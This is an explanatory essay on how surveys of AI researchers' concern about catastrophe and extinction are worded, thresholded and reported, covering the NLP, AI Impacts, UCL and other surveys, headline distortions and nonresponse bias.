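# How the share of AI researchers who fear catastrophe is put into words and numbers

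## What do surveys say about how many AI researchers fear catastrophe?

Since 2016, several research groups have polled people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about the harm it might do, including human extinction. The public mostly hears the results as proportions, such as a percentage, "one researcher in three", or simply "many". The share counted as worried ranges from 3% to more than three quarters, depending on the survey. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. One team asks whether a disaster is plausible, another asks how probable it is, and another asks people to name their single greatest worry. Writers can also describe the same result in different ways. For example, 36% is both "more than a third" and "a minority". Psychologists and linguists have studied for decades whether readers understand such wordings the same way, mostly on topics other than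 AI.

A respondent is a person whose survey answer the researchers counted. The share is the proportion of respondents who gave a certain answer. The complement is the rest of the respondents, so if 36% agreed with a statement, the complement is the 64% who did not.

### The 36% result

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, the team asked them about roughly thirty statements, including "It is plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause ...". The survey was aimed at active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The team counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327 answered. Of those who took a side on the statement about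 catastrophe, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

A reporter with that result in hand could write any of these sentences:

- One in three NLP researchers thinks AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.
- More than a third of NLP researchers think so.
- Many experts think so.
- Most NLP researchers disagreed that AI could plausibly cause such a catastrophe.

All four phrasings are accurate or nearly so. "One in three" rounds 36 percent down to 33. "More than a third" is correct for those who took a side. "Many" is hard to dispute because it has no exact meaning. "Most disagreed" is also correct, and it is the only phrasing that describes the researchers who disagreed rather than those who agreed.

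Writers varied the wording. Michael and colleagues wrote "about a third" next to the exact figure and "a substantial minority" elsewhere in the same paper. Improve the News' *Survey*, a short news item on the study, has "36% of Researchers" in the headline and "one-third of researchers" in the commentary underneath. The item also describes the researchers as fearing a catastrophe in the headline and warning of one in the commentary, although they had agreed, some of them weakly, only that a catastrophe was plausible.

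The 36% combines respondents who agreed with those who only weakly agreed. The survey offered four positions (agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree) with no neutral option, and told respondents to pick one of the weak options even if they leaned only slightly. The figure leaves out everyone who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed, or preferred not to say. Michael and colleagues report that such answers made up less than 20% of responses on every question, and less than 10% on three quarters of them.

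That omission can determine whether a sentence is true. Suppose 10% of respondents declined to take a side on the catastrophe statement. The 36% would then be 36% of the other 90%, or about 32% of all respondents, so "more than a third of respondents" would be false. "Most disagreed" would be true even if 20% had declined, because those who disagreed would still make up 51% of all respondents.

Respondents who disagreed with the statement could still be worried about AI. Respondents criticized the statement a lot, and some objected that all-out nuclear war set the bar far too high and that they would have agreed to something milder. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% understates how many are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That seems fair for negative impacts in general, but it does not show that more than 36% expect a catastrophe as large as the one the statement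 described. Some of those who agreed may not worry much about such a catastrophe, because "plausible" is a weak word.

Researchers gave these answers before ChatGPT came out, when the language models that impressed them were GPT-3 and PaLM, so 36% is too old to quote as the view of the field in late 2026. The result is still useful for comparing one wording with another, because respondents sorted themselves into two groups and no analyst had to decide afterwards how worried a person must be to count. The two percentages add up to 100, so a writer can subtract either from 100 to describe the other group.

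### The later surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, polling authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 editions. The 2022 survey drew on authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four more venues, which helped raise the number of respondents from 738 to 2,778. The researchers asked respondents to estimate dates and probabilities rather than accept or reject statements. Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

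Their paper came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, but the respondents answered in the autumn of 2023, so a writer who cites it as a 2025 study is citing opinions that were two years old at publication. AI Impacts has since released a newer edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with answers from 2024. The project calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents of the year before.

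In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They add that the organisation behind the AI Impacts series focuses on existential risk, meaning risk to the survival of humanity. Grace and colleagues grant part of the point, describing their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The objection is a good reason not to treat the answers as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to use them to estimate the share of researchers who are worried.

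O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That claims more than the survey question can show, because the 3% leaves out researchers who worry about extinction but worry more about something else.

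The same paper describes a survey by Bao and colleagues that grouped 2,352 AI scientists by the pattern of their answers. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. A reporter could count everyone in that group as either worried or enthusiastic about AI.

A much smaller survey, Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the reasons for disagreement. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about a hundred doctoral students, some twenty LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", before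 and after reading a short text about AI.

Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). In the same sitting, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. A person can consistently find the public alarm exaggerated and still want engineers to keep the danger in mind. But it means that a headline about worried experts and another about sceptical ones could both accurately cite this one small survey.

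Field found that opinions clustered. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and, if necessary, switch off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, and Field takes this as a reason to teach those ideas more widely. The correlation could equally arise because people who are already worried read about the subject.

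The results depend a good deal on who is in the sample. Asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or some ten people. A mailing list with more safety researchers would have produced a more worried sample. The five-point scale also has a neutral midpoint, so the 23% outside Field's 77% includes both people who disagreed and people who had no view either way. The 64% in the NLP survey includes no neutral respondents.

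The most recent figure comes from a press article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026, Digital Journal, 7 November). It reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. This doesn't show that the share of worried researchers has grown from 36% in 2022 to a majority, because the new figure measures support for a policy. A researcher may think a catastrophe plausible but oppose a slowdown because competitors would carry on, or may want a slowdown because of lost jobs. "More than half" could also mean anything from 51% upwards. Establishing a trend would require the organiser's own account of the wording and of who was invited, as well as an earlier survey that put the same question to the same sort of people.

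| Survey | Date of the answers | Respondents | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 authors of NLP papers | Agree or disagree with a statement, no neutral option |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 edition | June–August 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | State probabilities and dates |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 edition | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | State probabilities and dates |
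| AI Impacts, 2024 edition | 2024 | 1,580 authors from leading venues | Give expectations about AI's progress and impacts |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | Name one greatest worry, among other questions |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers | Rate statements on a five-point scale |
| Sandle | Reported November 2026 | AI researchers | Give a view on slowing or stopping frontier AI |

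### A share of researchers is not a probability of catastrophe

People confuse the share of researchers who fear catastrophe with the probability of catastrophe, which is how likely an individual researcher thinks it is. Both are percentages, and both appear in the same news stories.

Ten imaginary researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 90%. The median, the value in the middle of the list, is 5%. The mean is 15.8%, because the single answer of 90% raises it. Calculating the share who are concerned requires a probability threshold, the stated chance at or above which a researcher counts as concerned. Four of the ten are concerned if the threshold is 10%, seven if it is 5%, and one if it is 50%. So "5%", "16%", "40%" and "70%" can all describe the same ten people, but only the last two are shares of researchers.

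*Thousands of AI Authors* includes a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results gives probabilities and shares of respondents in the same passage. It reports that the median respondent gave 5% or more, and that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two and conclude that researchers put the chance of extinction at a third to a half, or that only 5% of them are worried.

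Specialists also make mistakes when reporting these surveys. Summarising AI Impacts' forecasts of when machines will outperform people, Field writes that "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". According to Grace and colleagues, 2061 was the year by which the 2016 survey's pooled forecast reached a 50% chance. The 10% is therefore presumably also a probability, not the share of experts who named 2026. Field also describes respondents who gave "at least" a 10% chance of catastrophe as having given more than 10%. This excludes anyone who answered exactly 10%, a likely answer because people like round numbers. Among the ten imaginary researchers, the change reduces the number counted as concerned from four to two.

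In the NLP survey, 36% of respondents agreed that a catastrophe is plausible, but they did not say how probable they thought it was. One researcher may call a 1% chance plausible, while another may consider a 5% chance too remote to call plausible. Their answers therefore can't be converted into an estimate of the danger.

Expert panels usually report probabilities instead of the share of experts who fear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and practised forecasters, does this. So does *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their judgements between rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI and judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. This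 figure is a count of risks and doesn't mean that three in four experts fear catastrophe. A catastrophe in this study can mean more than a million deaths, or financial losses above 100 billion US dollars, which is a far lower threshold than all-out nuclear war.

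## Why does one survey produce several different shares?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share of researchers who count as concerned can be 38%, 41%, 47%, 51% or 58%, depending on which question and probability threshold an analyst chooses. An analyst can also use the same survey to say that 68% of respondents are optimists.

### How answers become a share

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence". Grace and colleagues defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume such machines will exist one day, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction.

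A respondent might give these outcomes probabilities of 20%, 40%, 20%, 15% and 5%, in that order. The analyst uses only the last number, the chance of an extremely bad outcome, to decide whether this person counts as concerned. The person does at a threshold of 5%, but not at 10%. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The difference is about 540 people who gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. If any chance above zero were enough, the share would be at least 64%, because that many respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

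The answers don't show which threshold is right. In IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), a reporter asked Katja Grace whether the survey's 5% figure was good or bad news, and she called it "totally bad news". Someone who thinks of 5% as a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying may want a threshold well below 5%, while someone who suspects that people write 5% when they mean "probably not" may want one of 20% or more.

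The share above a threshold can also change a lot while the median answer stays the same. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% a year later. The median was 5% both times. A reporter could write that the concerned share had fallen by about a fifth, or that researchers' median estimate had not changed.

Results also differ between groups of respondents. Most respondents (58%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but slightly less than half (48%) of those who had worked in their field for at least twenty years did.

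### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

Grace and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each respondent gave to good and bad outcomes. They call the 68% who rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones net optimists. The imaginary respondent above, who gave 60% to good outcomes and 20% to bad ones, is a net optimist and also counts as concerned at the 5% threshold. A respondent can be both, just as a patient can expect an operation to go well and still see a 5% chance of dying in it.

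Among the net optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Together with the other figures, this allows a rough division of every 100 respondents:

- About 33 were net optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%.
- About 35 were net optimists who gave it less than 5%.
- About 25 were not net optimists and gave it at least 5%.
- About 7 were not net optimists and gave it less than 5%.

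Most of these respondents are optimistic, and most see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but only a third fit both descriptions. So "most researchers are optimistic but see at least a 5% chance of disaster" is false. "Most optimists see at least a 5% chance" is also false, though only narrowly.

Likewise, 59% of the net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. A headline that divides researchers into a hopeful camp and a fearful camp hides the many who consider both extremes possible.

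### Three questions about extinction

The survey software also randomly gave each respondent one of three questions that dealt more directly with human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The plain question was how probable it was that "future AI advances" would cause this. The control question was how probable it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The hundred-year question was the plain question with a time limit of 100 years.

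| What respondents judged in 2023 | Which answers count | Share | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | Good outcomes more likely than bad | 68% | 2,704 |
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | At least 5% for "extremely bad" | 58% | 2,704 |
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | At least 10% for "extremely bad" | 38% | 2,704 |
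| Extinction or similar, plain question | At least 10% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Extinction or similar, control question | At least 10% | 51% | 661 |
| Extinction or similar, hundred-year question | At least 10% | 41% | 655 |
| Whether people's concerns about AI risk come from misunderstanding AI research | "Almost entirely" or "to a large extent" | 55% | 671 |
| Whether society should give AI safety research more priority | "More" or "much more" | 70% | 1,329 |

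The share was lower for the hundred-year question than for the plain one, as it should be, because the plain question also covers disasters more than a hundred years away. The share was higher for the control question than for the plain one, at 51% against 47%, and so was the median, at 10% against 5%. This is strange, because extinction caused by humanity's inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI, so nobody should give the control question a higher probability than the plain one.

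The same thing had happened to the medians in 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests this was because different people answered each question and the median fell close to the divide between those who said 5% and those who said 10%. When many people give round numbers, a few extra answers on one side of the divide can double the median. The shares changed much less than the medians, and with groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points. But the question about control got higher answers in both years, so the wording may also have had an effect, perhaps because mentioning a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

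*Expert survey on AI risk* (2024), a news article on the results, describes the answers as broadly consistent, between 5% and 10% however the question was put. That is a fair description of the medians, but the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 41% to 51% across the extinction questions, so it could be reported as either a minority or a majority.

The last two rows of the table show how a writer could give a very different impression of the survey by choosing a different question. "Most AI researchers think fears about AI come largely from misunderstanding" and "most AI researchers want more work on AI safety" are both accurate reports of the same survey. A researcher could hold both views, for example by thinking that the public worries about the wrong dangers.

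### "At least 10%" or "more than 10%"

Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the section on the three extinction questions, they write that between 41% and 51% estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. Only one of these wordings can be right for the 51%, because only "at least" includes respondents who answered exactly 10%.

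The 51% is the share of respondents who answered "at least 10%", not "more than 10%". The control question, which produced the figure, had a median answer of 10%, and no more than half of the answers can lie above the median. Rounding does not explain the difference, because BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* quotes an earlier version of the abstract that gave the figure as 51.4%. A chart in the paper's appendix also has the label "10% or higher".

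Many respondents answer in round numbers, so confusing "at least 10%" with "more than 10%" can turn a majority into a minority. For example, if 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 12% of respondents answered exactly 10%, only 39% answered more than 10%.

The share depends on whether answers exactly at the threshold are counted. On the question about the long-run effects of AI, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The median was 5%, so no more than half can have answered above 5%, and at least 8% of respondents, more than 200 people, must have answered exactly 5%. The claim "most researchers see at least a 5% chance" is therefore true, but it becomes false if "at least" is changed to "more than".

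### The 3% who named existential risk

The much smaller 3% in the University College London survey comes from 3,718 written replies to the open-ended question about respondents' one greatest worry. Because respondents answered in their own words, O'Donovan and colleagues had to create categories, which social scientists call codes, and sort replies such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" into them.

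The research team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it did not help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the replies by hand and arrived at 65 codes. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and sorted all the replies, giving each one up to three codes. Existential risk received 3.4%, or about 126 replies. The most common code, malicious use, received 10.6%.

Several other codes cover related worries. "Alignment and control", which covers keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control, received 4.0%. In one example reply, the respondent mentions making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it is "aligned with our interests". "Disempowerment" received 1.0%. The AI Impacts survey groups permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity with extinction, while in London it was a separate category. The three codes add up to 8.4%, or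 less if some replies carried two of them. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

Broader categories would also increase the shares for other worries. The team found that nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the codes are combined, few researchers named extinction when they could name only one thing. This is a finding about their priorities that the AI Impacts questions could not have produced.

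People's top worry is still a poor measure of how many are worried. Only 8.8% of replies to the open question were about misinformation, but when the same survey asked respondents to choose from a list of possible harms, 77% chose misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3% figure for extinction likewise doesn't show that 97% of AI researchers are unconcerned about it.

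If 38% to 51% of researchers really believe that AI has at least a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad, we would expect more of them to call it their greatest worry. The gap seems unlikely to be due only to the two surveys reaching different people in different years. People asked about their worries may think of harms they can already see, or the probabilities researchers give may not be firm beliefs.

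*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that machine-learning researchers talk about AI less seriously than one would expect if half of them saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. A commenter objected that this treats the survey answers as the researchers' considered judgements. A person can write "10%" in a box and not act on it. If that is common, the AI Impacts shares measure how many researchers are willing to state such a number, which is weaker than fearing catastrophe.

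### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich says almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

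The objection about the assumption applies to only some of the shares. The 58%, 38% and 68% come from the question in which respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence. The extinction questions did not require this assumption, yet they produced higher shares at the 10% threshold. So the assumption does not explain why so many respondents gave high probabilities. The format may explain part of the difference, because respondents divided 100% among five outcomes in the first question and gave a single number in the others.

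Dietterich also makes a wider complaint that is harder to dismiss, which is that the questions put the idea of extinction into people's heads. The UCL team did not mention extinction in its open question, and few people brought it up. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. That may make the survey seem less focused on doom, but it does not show what people would have said if nobody had asked them for a probability of extinction.

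Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it could do it. Two respondents who both answer 10% may therefore be thinking of quite different events. AI Impacts concedes in its FAQ that because the questions also cover severe disempowerment, nobody can tell how much of a given probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in written comments. Shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead readers.

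O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize probability questions for leaving respondents no room to describe a risk in other terms. Respondents who can only enter a number cannot say that they worry about who controls AI, or that they think the question is badly framed. Open questions let them say so, but whoever codes the answers must then decide what counts as a worry about extinction.

The numbers may also depend on the answer format. Grace and colleagues describe a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers responded the same way, most of their estimates would fall below any threshold that reporters use.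 AI Impacts doubts that they would, because someone whose real estimate is a tiny fraction of a percent would probably type 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents gave answers far above 5%. No one seems to have tested this by giving AI researchers the lightning format.

The data journalist Amanda Shendruk is a harsher critic. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she calls a stated probability of AI extinction "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches only yields another hunch. Grace's answer to this kind of criticism is that people used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and even uncertain guesses disprove that. This seems right, but although the shares are good evidence that concern is common, they are weak evidence that it stands at 47% rather than 41%, since a respondent with only a hunch could as easily have written 5% as 10%.

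Some researchers also question AI Impacts' motives. It has received money from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into existential risk, and they told Scientific American that this may have shaped the questions. Grace replied that views within AI Impacts vary more than outsiders think. The full wording of the questions is public, so readers can use the results without settling the matter.

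### The claim about half of AI researchers

In 2023, the most widely repeated version of these results was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. In March, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology used it in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), which asks readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half of its engineers have warned of a 10 percent chance that it will crash. The essay says the survey covered more than 700 academics and researchers. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) quotes the key sentence, in which "half of those surveyed" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

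This sentence is based on the control question, which most of the survey's 738 respondents never saw. In 2022, only 162 people answered it. Their median answer was 10%, so about 81 people gave 10% or more. Another 149 people answered the plain question, and their median was 5%. If the essay had used that result, half the engineers would have warned of a 5% chance of a crash.

The essay also left out the words about human inability to control AI, so readers could not tell which question it relied on. A month later, Tegmark (2023) made a still simpler claim in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of "causing human extinction", with no mention of disempowerment. Further down, he called them "half of all AI researchers". Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, compared them to astronomers warning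 about an asteroid.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in a 2023 blog post and was not convinced. There is good reason to doubt it, because eighty-one people are a small basis for a statement about a whole field, and those who answered may not have been typical of it. A writer who reports only the highest of several results also makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

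Later evidence, though, gave the claim's number more support. AI Impacts asked the control question again in the autumn of 2023, and 51% of the 661 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. On the plain question, 47% did. Once the 2023 results came out, "about half of those surveyed" was a reasonable summary of both questions. The data still didn't support saying "half of all AI researchers" or mentioning only "extinction".

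Campaigners have also used the 2022 data more carefully. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page supporting a book about the dangers of AI, gives both the share and the threshold. It says that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and it keeps the survey's own example of extinction. But it gives the base as 738 people when only 559 answered, so a reader would think about 350 researchers were worried instead of about 270.

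### Headlines from the same data

Many reporters who covered the 2023 results wrote about a probability instead of any of the shares above. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median answer as the researchers' shared view, although they disagreed widely and a good many would reject 5% as far too high or far too low. The opening sentence gives the same 5% for AI that becomes "uncontrollable" and wipes out humanity, but the question about losing control had a median of 10%. The article also reports that roughly half of the optimists saw a "non-zero" possibility of extinction. The actual finding was that 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share who gave a non-zero chance must be at least as large, because it also includes anyone who answered 1% or 2%.

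Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reports in its text that a majority of respondents see a risk of 5% or more. The headline leaves out that this is a majority view, so it sounds like a joint finding about the size of the danger. Someone who read only the headline would not know that 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. In the same article, Grace says that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage.

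Scientific American made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction, turning a probability into a share. It reported that half of respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more, apparently based on the median. A median of 5% means that at least half gave 5% or more, but the share can be higher, and it was 58% on the question about long-run effects.

Other headlines give the share but omit the threshold. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* reports on a talk by Tristan Harris, who co-wrote the New York Times essay. Harris had said that half of researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. Without the 10 percent, the headline describes all researchers who think extinction is possible. That group is probably much larger than half, so the headline may understate how many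 researchers accept the possibility while making their view sound firmer than it was.

IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives neither a share nor a probability. This wording is hard to call wrong, but readers learn very little from it, because "many" fits every share in the table and "a chance" fits every probability above zero.

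Tech Brew's headline about the UCL survey describes researchers as "split" on how AI will affect society. In that survey, 54% thought AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues combine the first two groups and write that 87% think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. A more pessimistic writer could combine the last two and report that 42% do not think the benefits outweigh the risks. "Split" suggests two sides of similar size, which fits 54% and 42% better than 54% and 9%.

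The public also hears the number 10% from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed this alongside estimates from other well-known people, including 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. These individual opinions don't show what share of researchers agree. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade" correctly but then changes the timeframe, describing the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

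## How much can a low response rate distort the share?

About 5% of the researchers the NLP survey was meant to cover answered it, and 36% of those respondents found an AI catastrophe plausible. Two kinds of error can make that share differ from the share in the whole field. Sampling error arises by chance, because a different random group would have given a slightly different share. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answered differ in opinion from those who did not.

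### The margin of error

News reports usually mention only sampling error, as a margin of error. For a share p among n respondents, the standard 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.36 and n = 327, the margin is 0.052, or about 5 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 31% to 41%. If a team repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true share.

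The margin of error assumes that the team picks people at random and that all of them reply. The formula ignores people who didn't reply, so 327 replies to 400 invitations would have the same margin as 327 replies to 40,000. More replies shrink the margin, but they don't remove nonresponse bias. The 38% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey comes from 2,704 people and has a margin of less than 2 points, so it is a precise estimate for the kind of researcher who answers AI Impacts surveys, but it may not be accurate for AI researchers as a whole.

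### The size of the bias

Call the response rate r, the share among respondents p, and the share among everyone else q. The share in the whole population is then rp + (1 − r)q. Subtracting this from p gives the bias:

bias = (1 − r) × (p − q)

The bias is the nonresponse rate times the difference in share between those who answered and those who did not. In the NLP survey, 95% of the researchers did not answer, and 36% of the respondents agreed with the statement about catastrophe. If only 26% of the nonrespondents would have agreed, the bias would be 0.95 × 10, or 9.5 points, and the true share would be 26.5%. If 36% of them would have agreed, there would be no bias despite the low response rate.

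Raising the response rate from 5% to 15% would reduce the bias in the first case from 9.5 points to only 8.5. At these response rates, the difference between p and q affects the bias much more, but the survey can't measure that difference because nobody knows q.

### The worst case

The economist Charles Manski studies what data can show when researchers assume nothing about the people who are missing. If a fraction r of the population responds to a survey and a fraction p of those respondents agree, the share of the whole population that agrees must lie between rp, when no nonrespondent would have agreed, and rp + 1 − r, when all of them would have. For the NLP survey, r is 327/6,323, or 5.2%, so the bounds are about 2% and 97%.

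Counting people gives the same bounds on the share. If all 327 respondents took a side, about 118 agreed and 209 disagreed. The survey alone therefore shows only that at least 118 of the 6,323 researchers agree and at least 209 disagree. The distance between the bounds always equals the nonresponse rate. For the 38% in the AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of 15%, the bounds are about 6% and 91%.

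These bounds are valid because they don't depend on any guess about the nonrespondents. But they are usually far too wide to be useful, because both ends require an extremely unlikely pattern of responses. The share can be 2% only if every NLP researcher who finds a catastrophe plausible took the survey, and 97% only if every researcher who rejects the idea took it.

Manski and Jeff Dominitz apply this reasoning to election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (2024). Pollsters often weight their data, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and region. Dominitz and Manski call weighting useless if the pollster knows nothing about how nonrespondents would have answered. A pollster who is willing to assume a limit on how far nonrespondents differ from respondents gets a narrower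 range. If the NLP researchers who didn't respond differ from those who did by at most 10 points, the true share is between 26.5% and 45.5%. If they could differ by 20 points, it is between 17% and 55%, so the researchers who agree could be a majority. Anyone who reports only 36% with a margin of 5 points is assuming that the two groups don't differ.

### One survey, several response rates

For the UCL survey, O’Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it. The analysis covers 4.3%, because the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

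AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its 2023 survey. It counted anyone who answered at least one question and excluded 1,607 email addresses that did not work. To make the two surveys comparable, the table below gives percentages of all the addresses each team wrote to.

| Who counts | UCL, 2024 (99,516 addresses) | AI Impacts, 2023 (20,066 addresses) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
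| Answered at least one question | Not reported | 2,778 (13.8%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares its own 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey, which makes its rate nearly four times as high. This compares a fairly generous count of its own responses with the strictest count of UCL's. AI Impacts had a much higher rate on any definition, but counting only people who finished, its rate was two and a half times UCL's.

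Whether the response rate rose or fell can depend on how it is defined. According to Grace and colleagues, 17% of the people they contacted took the survey in 2022 and 15% in 2023. But 73% of respondents finished it in 2022 and 95% in 2023, so if only finished questionnaires count, the rate rose from about 12% to 14%.

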